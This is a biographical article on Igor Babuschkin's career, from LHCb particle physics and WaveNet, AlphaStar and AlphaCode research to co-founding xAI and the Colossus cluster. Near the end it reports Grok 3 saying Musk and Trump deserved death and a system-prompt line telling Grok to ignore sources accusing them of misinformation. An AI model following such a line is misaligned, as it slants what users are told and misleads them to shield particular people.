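# Igor Babuschkin: from particle physics to DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and River AI

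## Physics training, the LHCb experiment and the move into AI

Igor Babuschkin is an engineer and AI researcher who began in particle physics and later worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and at OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models. In 2023 he co-founded the AI company xAI with Elon Musk, and in 2026 he founded River AI, which sells tools for adapting AI models to a customer's own needs. His career in outline:

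- 2014–2015: student at TU Dortmund, a technical university in western Germany, with a stay in 2014 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva
- 2016: at CERN and the University of Manchester, as a member of the LHCb experiment
- around January 2017: moves to DeepMind
- before 2023: OpenAI
- 2023: co-founds xAI
- August 2025: leaves xAI and starts Babuschkin Ventures, an investment firm
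- 2026: founds River AI

### What LHCb measures

LHCb is one of the four large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide. It studies particles that contain a beauty or a charm quark. According to the University of Birmingham's *The LHCb Experiment*, its main goals are to study CP violation, a slight difference in behaviour between matter and antimatter, and to search for physics beyond the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles. Much of that search is indirect. An undiscovered heavy particle can shift the rate of a rare decay even if no collider has the energy to produce it. STFC's *PhD studentship on LHCb*, a presentation for prospective students, puts the reach of this method at about 100 TeV. The LHC collided protons at 13 TeV when Babuschkin worked there.

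At the LHC, particles with a b quark tend to fly off close to the direction of the beam, so LHCb covers only a cone on one side of the collision point, out to about 15 degrees. These particles typically travel a few millimetres before they decay. The detector therefore has to distinguish tracks that start at the collision from tracks that start slightly away from it. *Study of $b\bar{b}$ correlations in high energy proton-proton collisions* (LHCb collaboration, 2017) gives the resolution on the distance between a track and the collision point as $15 + 29/p_T$ micrometres, where $p_T$ is the particle's momentum across the beam in GeV/c. At a $p_T$ of 2 GeV/c, this is about 30 micrometres, less than the width of a typical human hair.

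LHCb needs heavy software partly because it produces far more data than anyone could store. Bunches of protons cross at a nominal rate of 40 million times a second, so a filter called the trigger has to select events while the experiment runs. Electronics make the first cut and software makes the next two. *Recent results from LHCb* (Petridis, 2016) describes how the software worked in 2015. Its first stage partly reconstructed each event and looked for displaced tracks or pairs of muons. The system then held the surviving events on disk long enough to align and calibrate the detector, which took minutes. The second stage made the final selection with close to the full precision of a later analysis. It passed on 12,500 events a second, or 0.6 gigabytes a second, which is about one crossing in 3,200.

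Events that the trigger rejects are permanently lost. In a talk at CERN, *Data science in LHCb*, Head (2015) listed choosing which events to keep among the experiment's routine uses of machine learning, along with reconstructing events and extracting the physics results. A young physicist on LHCb in those years could hardly avoid machine learning.

More software comes in after storage, as the 2017 paper shows. Its question was how a b quark and its antiquark move relative to each other when one collision produces both, since the angle between them depends on the process that made them. The physicists selected collisions with two J/ψ mesons (a particle that b hadrons sometimes decay into), each identified by the two muons it leaves behind. Some of these candidates were chance combinations of unrelated muons. To separate them statistically, the team fitted the two measured masses, $m_1$ and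 $m_2$, with the function

$$F(m_1,m_2) = N_{SS}\,S(m_1)S(m_2) + \tfrac{N_{SB}}{2}\big(S(m_1)B'(m_2) + B'(m_1)S(m_2)\big) + N_{BB}\,B''(m_1,m_2)$$

Here $S$ is the peak that a real J/ψ produces, and $B'$ and $B''$ are smooth background shapes. The three $N$s are the numbers of candidates with two, one and no real mesons. The fit gave 2,066, 2,066 and 945, so only about two in five candidates were the real pairs the physicists wanted. They then corrected each pair for the chance that the detector and trigger would have missed it, which they estimated largely by simulating collisions, decays and the detector's response. The corrected angles agreed well with theory.

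### Dortmund, CERN and Manchester

Babuschkin first appears at CERN as a TU Dortmund student who proposed a computer game at its annual hackathon, according to *New game trades clicks for physics discoveries* in the particle physics magazine Symmetry. Players click on a detector to produce collisions, turn the data into publications and grant money, and spend the money on staff who click for them. Five students built the game in 48 hours and won, and more than 50,000 people visited its page in the first week. The team's page, *Particle Clicker*, dates the hackathon to 2014. The project description on CERN's *Particle Clicker* page lists Babuschkin's CERN email address next to the GitHub account "ibab", which ties him to the software under that account.

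His next step is less clear. In the August 2025 post announcing his departure from xAI, Babuschkin called himself a former "particle physics PhD student at CERN", but a press profile mentions only a master's course at Dortmund in 2014–2015 and three months at CERN in 2014. The author list of the LHCb collaboration's 2017 paper places him at the University of Manchester's School of Physics and Astronomy. The archive entry for *root_pandas* (2016), a software package released from the ibab account that February, lists its first author's affiliation as "CERN, University of Manchester", which fits Babuschkin.

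CERN awards no degrees, so doctoral students there enrol at a university, which in his case was probably Manchester. His description of himself as a PhD student is therefore credible, but no thesis or degree record documents a completed doctorate. According to his GitHub profile, he joined Google's group on the site in January 2017, at most two years after his master's course. A British doctorate in particle physics usually takes three years or more, so he most likely left for DeepMind without finishing.

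His publication record does little to show what he worked on. FIT FORTHEM's *Igor Babuschkin* page, part of a research catalogue hosted at the University of Palermo, has an incomplete list of his papers that includes nine from LHCb, dated 2016 to 2018. But LHCb signs its papers as a collaboration, with hundreds of names in alphabetical order, and has about 1,000 authors from 87 institutes, according to the STFC presentation. On a 2016 paper about charm mesons in the University of Oxford's publication listing, Babuschkin is the thirtieth author, directly after M. Baalouch, because of his surname. Such lists recognise membership and shared work on the detector and its software. The 2017 paper uses collisions from 2011 and 2012, before his first known stay at CERN, and it came out after he had moved to Google. None of these papers is evidence that Babuschkin himself made a discovery.

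### Software for physicists

His code is better evidence of individual work. The clearest case is root_pandas, a Python package that connects two ways of handling data. Particle physicists keep their collisions in files of a format called ROOT, which belongs to a large C++ analysis system of the same name. Data scientists who work in Python mostly use pandas, a library that holds data in tables called DataFrames. The package loads the first into the second and writes the result back:

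```python
from root_pandas import read_root

df = read_root('collisions.root', 'events', columns=['mass', 'pt'])
selected = df[df['pt'] > 2]
selected.to_root('selected.root', key='events')
```

The second line of code reads two quantities into a table with one row per event. The third keeps the rows with a transverse momentum above 2, and the last saves them as a ROOT file that colleagues can open with their usual tools. The steps are simple, but they let physicists use the Python libraries that data scientists outside physics were building, including those for machine learning.

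Work on the package continued after he left the field. piwheels' *root_pandas* page lists twelve releases between January 2016 and July 2019, ten of them after he had joined Google's group, so other people probably did much of the later work. According to Ecosyste.ms' entry, the package moved to Scikit-HEP, a community project for physics software in Python, where its last changes date from about 2021. Work may have stopped partly because better tools arrived. The package relied on another library that needs the C++ system installed, whereas Scikit-HEP's *Uproot* reads ROOT files without it.

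Two other projects on Babuschkin's profile concern fits like the one in the J/ψ analysis. python-mle performs maximum likelihood estimation, which searches for the parameter values in a formula that make the observed data most probable. TensorProb was a more ambitious framework for building statistical models, based on TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine learning library. Its documentation described it as still under construction. Babuschkin belonged to the GitHub group that developed TensorProb, but the profile does not show how much of the code he wrote.

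By March 2017 the most popular of his own projects on the profile was a TensorFlow version of WaveNet, a DeepMind system for generating speech. About 2,200 users had starred it, compared with 37 for root_pandas. DeepMind had published the WaveNet paper only in September 2016.

### Why he left physics

Babuschkin has explained the move twice in public. In the August 2025 post, he wrote that the search for new physics needed ever larger colliders and brought fewer discoveries. In *Own Your AI Experience* (2026), an interview the venture capital firm General Catalyst published a year later to mark River AI's funding round, he said he had gone into physics to understand the universe and to help people, and "That changed when AlphaGo came out." AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He recalled concluding from DeepMind's 2015 and 2016 results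 that the most exciting work of the next few years would be in AI.

The two explanations are compatible, since the first is a reason to leave physics and the second a reason to choose AI. The dates also fit. Babuschkin was still releasing physics software in February 2016, Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo that March, and Babuschkin had joined DeepMind by January 2017. His TensorFlow projects independently support the AlphaGo account.

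LHCb was making discoveries during his time there, which qualifies his complaint about colliders. The papers in the FIT FORTHEM catalogue include first observations of several decays and four unexpected structures in the decay of a B meson. None contradicted the Standard Model. A measurement of photon polarisation agreed with the model's prediction, and a search for the X(5568), a particle that another experiment had claimed, found no significant excess. For someone who hoped for new fundamental laws, "fewer discoveries" was a fair description. He gave both explanations about a decade after the event, each while starting a new AI venture, so they are weak evidence of which reason mattered more in 2016.

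The 2025 post also asked whether AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals the sum $1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + \dots$ for large enough $s$ and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, every zero of this function has real part exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood series at the negative even numbers. The zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread, so much of number theory depended on the answer. A proof found with AI settled the question in November 2026, fifteen months after the post. That is a striking result for his side of the argument, although a theory of new particles, unlike a proof, eventually needs new measurements.

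### The ideas behind his new field

Like the fits he knew from physics, a neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. The J/ψ fit had a handful of free parameters, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. During training, a program computes a penalty, usually $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2.3 if $p$ is 0.1 and 0.7 if $p$ is 0.5. The program then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the penalty, and moves each weight a small step that way. This is maximum likelihood again, applied to text instead of particle masses. A model that predicts well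 enough can also write, answer questions and produce code by generating text one token at a time.

A training run repeats this process continuously over a large body of data. For the biggest models, it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips have to exchange their results constantly, and a fault in one can stall the rest, so keeping a run going is a serious engineering job. Engineers regularly save copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, so that they can restart from the last good one.

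Babuschkin told General Catalyst that he had worked on reinforcement learning for ten years. The method suits problems where nobody can supply the right answer at each step. The model tries actions and receives a score, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. AlphaGo first learned to imitate strong human players, then played against versions of itself, with a win or a loss as the score. Each game gives only one score for a hundred or more moves, some good and some bad, so the method needs a great many games before it becomes clear which moves are useful.

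## Research at DeepMind and OpenAI before 2023

Babuschkin spent roughly four years at DeepMind and then moved to OpenAI, probably in 2020 or the first half of 2021. The computer science bibliography dblp lists DeepMind work under his name from 2017 to 2019, and he was one of four developers of Haiku, a DeepMind software library released in 2020. By July 2021 he was at OpenAI, where he co-authored *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). He was still there in early 2022, when *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) included a footnote to his name reading "Work conducted at DeepMind, now at OpenAI."

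He may have briefly returned to DeepMind after that, though the exact dates and purpose of any return are unknown. News reports of February 2023 about Musk's recruiting described him as having recently left DeepMind, which would put a second stay there between spring 2022 and early 2023. He told General Catalyst that he went from DeepMind to OpenAI, and then described his first meeting with Musk without mentioning a return. SiliconANGLE (2025) lists his jobs as research engineer at DeepMind and member of technical staff at OpenAI, but gives no dates. His publications don't settle the question, because papers often come out long after the work. One on AlphaStar dates from August 2023, when he was already at xAI.

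### Speech: WaveNet

Babuschkin's first known project at DeepMind was on speech synthesis. He is third of the 22 authors on *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li et al., 2017), which made the WaveNet system fast enough for a commercial product. He did not co-write the original WaveNet paper.

Digital sound is a list of numbers called samples, each of which records the sound wave at one instant. The 2017 system used 24,000 of them per second. WaveNet predicts each sample from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next token:

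$$p(x)=\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

WaveNet trains quickly because the whole recording already exists, so the network can process all its positions at once. It generates new speech slowly because it must finish each sample before starting the next. On a single Nvidia P100 chip, it produced 172 samples a second, so one second of speech took about 2 minutes and 20 seconds.

The solution was a second network, the "student", which turns random noise into speech. It computes each sample from a list of noise values $z$:

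$$x_t = z_t \cdot s(z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}) + \mu(z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

Here the network outputs $s$, which stretches the noise, and $\mu$, which shifts it. Each sample depends only on noise that is available from the start, not on earlier samples, so the chip can compute all the samples at once.

The student has the opposite weakness. Learning directly from recordings would be slow, since the program would have to work out, one step at a time, which noise could have produced each recording. The team therefore used a trained WaveNet as a "teacher". The student generates a clip, the teacher calculates how probable that clip is, and training adjusts the student to reduce

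$$D_{KL}(P_S\,\|\,P_T)=H(P_S,P_T)-H(P_S)$$

The first term is large when the teacher assigns the student's clips a low probability. The second measures how varied the student's output is, and subtracting it rewards variety. Without this second term, the student would learn to produce near silence. Van den Oord and colleagues explain this with white noise, a steady hiss made of random values around zero. The most probable value at every instant is zero, so the most probable clip is silent, even though real white noise never is. They also added penalties for whispering and bad pronunciation.

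The student produced more than 500,000 samples a second, about 20 times faster than real time and nearly 3,000 times faster than its teacher. Listeners gave both networks an average of 4.41 out of 5 for quality, against 4.19 for an older method that joins fragments of recorded speech. Google put the new system into its Assistant.

The paper does not list each author's contribution. Babuschkin's place as third of 22 authors suggests that he contributed substantially, and he does not claim a larger role. He told General Catalyst that he had worked on "generative models and text-to-speech with WaveNet".

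### AlphaStar: learning to play StarCraft II

After working on speech, he turned to reinforcement learning. His best-known project became AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with different units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with around $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step. Unlike in Go, players can see what their opponent is doing only when their own units are nearby.

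In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) first trained a network to imitate human players. It learned to predict the player's next action at each step of 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained it further on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. Imitation alone produced an agent better than 84% of ranked human players.

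Reinforcement learning came next, with a score of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A score this sparse makes new strategies hard to find. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it has not learned to fly them, so training pushes it back to ground units. The team used the human games to counter this, penalizing agents for straying too far from the imitation network and, in some games, giving them extra reward for following a build order taken from a human game. AlphaStar depended heavily on human data. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without any reached a rating of 149, while one with all of these aids reached 1,540.

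Choosing opponents was another difficulty. The simplest method is self-play, in which an agent trains against its current self, but the agent can cycle through strategies without improving. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor, but the fourth is no better than the first. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in similar loops.

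One remedy, fictitious self-play, is to train against all past versions equally. An agent that faces rock, paper and scissors in equal measure gains nothing by settling on one of them. But as the collection of past versions grows, the agent wastes many games on opponents it almost always beats. AlphaStar's designers therefore weighted the draw. If agent $A$ is learning, the probability that it meets a stored opponent $B$ is

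$$P(B)=\frac{f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_{C} f(\Pr[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

The sum runs over all the stored opponents. The paper does not specify the exponent $p$, but DI-engine, an open-source library with its own version of the method, uses a squared weighting. The table applies the squared weighting to three opponents. It also includes $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about equal strength and which the team used when an agent was struggling.

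| Win rate $x$ against the opponent | $(1-x)^2$ | Share of games | $x(1-x)$ | Share of games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

With the squared rule, an agent plays mostly against opponents that beat it, so it cannot make up for a weakness by winning more easily against others.

The team applied these rules in what it called a league, which trained twelve agents at once and regularly stored frozen copies of them as future opponents:

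- Three main agents, one per race, were the ones meant to face humans. They played 35% of their games as self-play and 50% against past players from the whole league under the weighted rule. The remaining 15% went to past opponents that had become a problem again.
- Three main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents. An exploiter did not have to be good at StarCraft in general, since one trick that worked was enough to expose a weakness.
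- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league, to find strategies that no stored player could handle.

The main exploiters restarted from the imitation network each time a copy was stored, and the league exploiters did so a quarter of the time. Restarting kept both from converging on one strategy.

In the smaller experiments, main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Self-play alone reached 1,519, nearly as high as the mixed method, but led to more forgetting. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. The league was meant to prevent this circling, which the ratings don't show.

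Training took 44 days and created almost 900 players. Each of the twelve agents had 16,000 games running at any time, or 192,000 in total. The network had 139 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as the later GPT-3.

*FootsiesGym* (2026), a test environment based on a fighting game, still uses the method for choosing opponents, but applies it to past copies of a single agent instead of a league.

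### AlphaStar against human players

An early version of AlphaStar played two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018 and won all ten games. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) dates these matches to January 2019, when the company presented them to the public.

The conditions favoured AlphaStar. Human players see detail only in the part of the map their camera shows and have to move it around, but this version of AlphaStar had no camera restriction. It also had looser limits on how often it could act. It played one race on one map, and TLO was not using his usual race. AlphaStar might therefore have won by seeing and clicking better than a human can, without having a better strategy. An early prototype that used a camera lost a further game to MaNa, which supported this objection.

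DeepMind changed the conditions for the final version of AlphaStar in consultation with professional players and Blizzard, the game's developer. AlphaStar had to use the game's camera and could make at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to an event on the screen. It had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it might react late to something unexpected.

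This version played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, against people who had agreed to take part. It won 61 of its 90 final games. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three were in Grandmaster, the game's highest league, and above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

The new limits largely resolved the objection about speed. AlphaStar's average number of effective actions per minute was slightly higher than the human average, but its peaks were lower, at 823 or less for every race, compared with 873 to 4,166 for humans. In the smaller experiments, removing the limit altogether lowered an agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,392, possibly because it then practised fast handling of units at the expense of strategy.

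AlphaStar still had some advantages over human players. It could select its units anywhere on the map more freely and aim more accurately at places outside the camera view. TLO judged the final version fair and wrote that it "doesn't feel superhuman", but he had advised the team and is an author of the paper.

The ranking is also a limited measure of AlphaStar's strength. TLO's rating was about 6,336, higher than any of AlphaStar's three, so the result does not put AlphaStar above the best professionals. Its opponents did not know whom they were facing, so they could not study it over many games to look for a weakness. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether players could find one this way.

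Babuschkin's role is better documented here than in the speech work. He is the paper's second author and one of 20 people listed as equal contributors. He helped design and build the system and was one of the paper's six main writers. This fits the description of him as a technical lead, although the paper does not use that title and lists Oriol Vinyals and David Silver as the team's leaders. Years later, he drew a lesson about AI safety from the project.

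### AlphaCode

Babuschkin has called AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, "my brainchild". Entrants in these contests read a problem description and write a complete program to solve it. The organisers provide a few example tests and check each entry against hidden ones.

AlphaCode combined language models with a very large number of attempts. DeepMind trained the models on 715 gigabytes of public code from GitHub and then fine-tuned them on past contest problems, meaning that it trained them further for this particular task. Faced with a new problem, the system worked in three steps:

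1. It generated up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, it added randomly chosen topic labels and difficulty ratings to the problem description.
2. It ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them. For roughly one problem in ten, no program survived.
3. It grouped the survivors by behaviour. A separate model invented new test inputs, and programs that gave the same outputs went into the same cluster. AlphaCode then submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

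Clustering works because programs can be wrong in many ways, but correct ones tend to give the same answers. Programs in a large cluster are therefore more likely to be correct, and submitting several from the same cluster would waste entries.

Generating a thousand times as many programs did not quite double the share of problems the largest model solved. With a thousand programs and ten submissions per problem, it solved 16.9% of the problems in one test set. With a million programs, it solved 31.8%, and clustering raised the figure to 34.2%.

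DeepMind also simulated entries in ten contests held in December 2021 on Codeforces, a programming competition site. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, about the level of the median entrant. Li and colleagues said this was the first time a computer system had been competitive with humans in such contests.

Coding models can now do far more than write single contest programs. In August 2026 Babuschkin told General Catalyst that a coding agent, together with his company's service, could implement "a very complex reinforcement learning run in 15 to 20 minutes". He was promoting a product, but the task he described would have been far beyond AlphaCode's abilities.

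The paper gives him a smaller role than "brainchild" suggests, saying that he "worked on initial prototypes of code generation models and contributed to infrastructure tools". He is not one of the 13 joint first authors. Yujia Li led the project and David Choi was its technical lead. Both also worked on early prototypes, as did Junyoung Chung. DeepMind collected the GitHub code for AlphaCode on 14 July 2021, the same month the OpenAI paper appeared with Babuschkin's name on it, so he had almost certainly left DeepMind before the final models existed. He may well have had the original idea, or been among the first to pursue it, but other people built the system that entered the contests.

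The AlphaCode paper also briefly warns of a long-term danger, that coding ability could lead to systems that rewrite and improve themselves. Babuschkin was one of 26 authors, so the warning is weak evidence of his own views at the time.

### OpenAI

Babuschkin told General Catalyst that he was drawn to OpenAI by its "scaling philosophy", the idea that larger models trained on more data keep getting better. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had convinced him that the company's approach was promising. He said he "helped on some large training runs" but did not name them. His publication list does not include the GPT-2 or GPT-3 papers, so he seems to have mentioned those models as his reason for joining, not as his own work.

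He also mentioned an interest in reasoning, which large models were then bad at. The clearest record of this interest is *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han et al., 2022), on which he is the fifth of six authors. The team trained a language model to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Much like AlphaStar, the model first learned from human examples, in this case written proofs, and then improved through practice, using whether Lean accepted a proof as feedback instead of wins and losses.

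Mathematics has no opponent, so self-play cannot supply problems of the right difficulty. If every statement is too hard, the model never succeeds and has nothing to learn from. The team instead gave it a large set of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The model attempted them all, the team added its successful proofs to the training data, and a newly trained model tried again. Each new model could prove somewhat harder statements. Over eight rounds on statements from Lean's main library, the share of unseen theorems that the model proved in a single attempt rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. For the same amount of computing, this worked much better than searching longer for proofs with an unchanged model.

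His other OpenAI papers include a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues, with dozens of authors, that introduced Codex, a language model for writing code. He also worked on "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its examples and only much later learns the general rule behind them. Another paper showed how to choose the settings of a large training run, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, by testing them on a much smaller model, which is useful to a company that can afford to train its largest model only once.

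The best evidence of Babuschkin's part in the large training runs is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which divides its credits by task. He appears once, under pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He is the first of 15 people listed, in alphabetical order, for "Optimization & architecture", which covers how training adjusts the model's weights and how the network is structured.

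This confirms that he contributed to GPT-4, but not that he led any part of it. The report does not list him among the 18 core contributors to pretraining, most of whom have a named area of responsibility, or under "training run babysitting", which meant monitoring the run. He is also not among the dozens of people credited for work on alignment, refusals and safety testing.

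## Co-founding and building xAI, 2023 to August 2025

Babuschkin's talks with Musk became public in late February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Information's *Fighting 'Woke AI,' Musk Recruits Team to Develop OpenAI Rival* (2023) reported that Musk had been approaching researchers about a new laboratory and was recruiting Babuschkin to lead the effort. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 but had since cut ties with it, was publicly criticising the safeguards that kept ChatGPT from offending people.

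In an interview that Reuters summarised in TechCentral's *Musk hires team to build ChatGPT rival* (2023), Babuschkin said that Musk's objective was not a chatbot with fewer content safeguards. He also said that the project was at an early stage, with no concrete plan for products, and that he had not yet officially joined it.

His denial fits poorly with what the company later sold. Its chatbot, Grok, had fewer safeguards than its rivals from the start. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that by February 2025 Grok also had an "Unhinged Mode", which gave deliberately offensive answers, according to the company's FAQ. Babuschkin may still have described the plan accurately as it stood in early 2023, before there was a product.

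Babuschkin later recalled that he and Musk talked for hours at their first meeting. Both felt that "a new AI company with a different kind of mission was ..." he wrote in his 2025 departure post, quoted by SiliconANGLE. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models. He launched xAI that July.

### The launch

The company's website went up on 12 July 2023, listing Musk and eleven other founders. Most had worked at Google or DeepMind, according to Fortune (2023). Babuschkin already knew some of them, including Manuel Kroiss, who had worked on AlphaStar with him, and Greg Yang, who came from Microsoft and had co-written with him the paper on choosing a large model's settings by testing a small one.

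Two days later the founders held a public audio discussion on Twitter. Musk said they aimed to build a good AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do the range of mental work people can) to understand the universe. He said nobody should call a system AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, and asked where the solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. The company also had a commercial aim, and Musk said it was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, as McBride and Metz (2023) reported in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*.

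Babuschkin spoke first after Musk. In Readwise's transcript of the discussion, he introduced himself as a former physicist who had always been passionate about understanding the universe. He named GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as one of his projects at OpenAI. He said that computing power per person had been an important indicator of success in every project he had worked on, so xAI's working principle would be to keep a small, expert team and give each member a lot of computing power.

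### Would a curious AI be safe?

Musk's safety plan was to make the AI "maximally curious" and "truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would have a reason to keep people around, because humanity is far more interesting than its absence. In his view, Mars is fascinating, but much less so than an Earth with people.

He also argued that programming a particular morality into an AI is risky because someone can invert it, whereas nobody can invert the laws of physics. He warned against teaching an AI to lie, citing HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew after receiving orders to hide the purpose of their mission.

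Dazed (2023) objected that human beings are curious about nature and have still destroyed rainforests and wiped out species. Being curious about something doesn't mean caring about its welfare. A biologist may find mice fascinating and still kill hundreds of them to learn how they work. A curious AI might likewise keep some people alive to study, or learn what it could from them and move on to something else, and Musk's argument doesn't rule this out.

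The argument about inversion fails for a related reason. True beliefs do not determine a system's goals, and accurate knowledge of chemistry is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor. Developers also have no reliable way to give a model exactly the goal they intend, and "curiosity" is no easier to specify than kindness. The case for honesty is stronger because people can more easily supervise a system that reports truthfully what it is doing, but such a system still needs good goals.

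Besides relying on curiosity, Musk called for a regulator to act as a referee, and said a delay of six to twelve months would be worthwhile if it made AGI safe. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, joined xAI as an adviser. Another founder, Kyle Kosic, thought the biggest danger was a few companies monopolising AI, and saw competition as the remedy.

None of the remarks clearly attributable to Babuschkin concerned safety, but the transcript mostly leaves speakers unnamed after the introductions, so he may have made one of the other comments. One unnamed founder said that safety depended on understanding how models work inside, just as building a safe rocket requires knowing how it works. In his 2025 post, Babuschkin wrote that Musk had warned of AI's dangers for years and that the two shared a vision of AI that benefits humanity. He did not say whether he accepted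 the argument from curiosity.

### What Babuschkin did at xAI

According to the same post, he first wrote many of the basic tools that xAI used to launch and manage training jobs. Such tools reserve a group of machines, start the same program on each, and restart the job from its last checkpoint when a machine breaks. Without them, researchers would spend much of their time on repairs. The work followed naturally from the large training runs he had helped with at OpenAI.

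Later he oversaw much of the company's engineering, including infrastructure, product and applied AI, though he gave no dates for the change. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, called him chief engineer and said another founder, Jimmy Ba, led research and safety. Zou (2026), in *xAI*, a profile for the investment firm Contrary, instead called Babuschkin a senior research lead.

### The Memphis supercluster

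Babuschkin described xAI's supercluster in Memphis, Tennessee, named Colossus, in more detail than any other project. It began with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. He wrote that industry veterans had said nobody could build it in 120 days. As the deadline approached, the machines were having trouble communicating over RDMA. Musk flew to the site and the infrastructure team followed. They worked through the night until they found the cause, a single wrong BIOS setting, and the training run then started.

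RDMA stands for remote direct memory access. On an ordinary network, the sending machine's processor copies the data into the operating system's memory and prepares it for sending, and the receiving machine's processor unpacks it and copies it again. With RDMA, the sending machine's network card reads the data directly from memory and the receiving machine's card writes it directly to where it belongs, so neither processor has to handle it.

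Training needs this speed because the chips constantly exchange results and have to wait for one another. Transfers can also slow down when several large ones crowd onto one link while others are idle. NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the network, said that its equipment kept data moving at 95% of capacity in Memphis, compared with 60% for standard Ethernet. If the company's figures for its own product are accurate, sending 100 gigabytes through an 800-gigabit port would take about 1.05 seconds on its network and 1.67 on standard Ethernet, a difference that adds up to days over hundreds of thousands of steps.

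The BIOS is the built-in software that sets up a computer's hardware before the operating system loads. Some of its options affect whether a network card can reach a chip's memory directly or has to go through the processor. Babuschkin did not say which setting was wrong. Such a mistake is hard to find because each machine can seem to work on its own, and the fault appears only when the machines try to exchange data.

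He was probably describing the night of 22 July 2024. Musk posted that day that training had begun at "~4:20am local time", according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk fires up the most powerful AI training cluster* (2024). NVIDIA says the first rack arrived 19 days before training started.

Other accounts give the building time as 122 days, measured to a later date. In a post of 2 September, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, Musk wrote that the cluster had come online that weekend, 122 days "from start to finish". The project would therefore have started around the beginning of May, less than three months before the July run. Training probably began on some of the chips while crews were still installing the rest, although Musk gave the figure of 100,000 both times. By any of these counts, the construction was exceptionally fast. Babuschkin listed "a maniacal sense of urgency" among the lessons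 he had learned from Musk.

### The Grok models

xAI released its main models at short intervals:

- November 2023: Grok-1, after about four months of work, for paying users of X (formerly Twitter)
- March 2024: Grok-1.5, which could take in 128,000 tokens at once, 16 times as many as before. At about the same time, xAI published the weights of Grok-1.
- August 2024: Grok-2, which became free to all X users that December
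- February 2025: Grok 3, trained in Memphis with, by xAI's account, ten times the computing power of earlier leading models
- July 2025: Grok 4, which could search the web and run code while working on an answer

xAI's models improved quickly. Zou reports that Grok-1 scored 23.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and that Grok-1.5 scored 50.6%. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judged Grok 3's reasoning to be about as good as that of OpenAI's strongest models, and called this incredible for a team that had started from scratch about a year earlier. Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. A "heavy" version, which had several agents work on the same problem, reached 50% on the text-only questions. It cost $300 a month, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025).

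### The Grok 3 system prompt

Within a week of the Grok 3 launch, users shared answers in which Grok said that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin publicly called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI patched it.

Then users found a new line in Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company places before every conversation. The line instructed the model to ignore all sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. On 23 February, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Babuschkin confirmed the change and called it "obviously not in line with our values".

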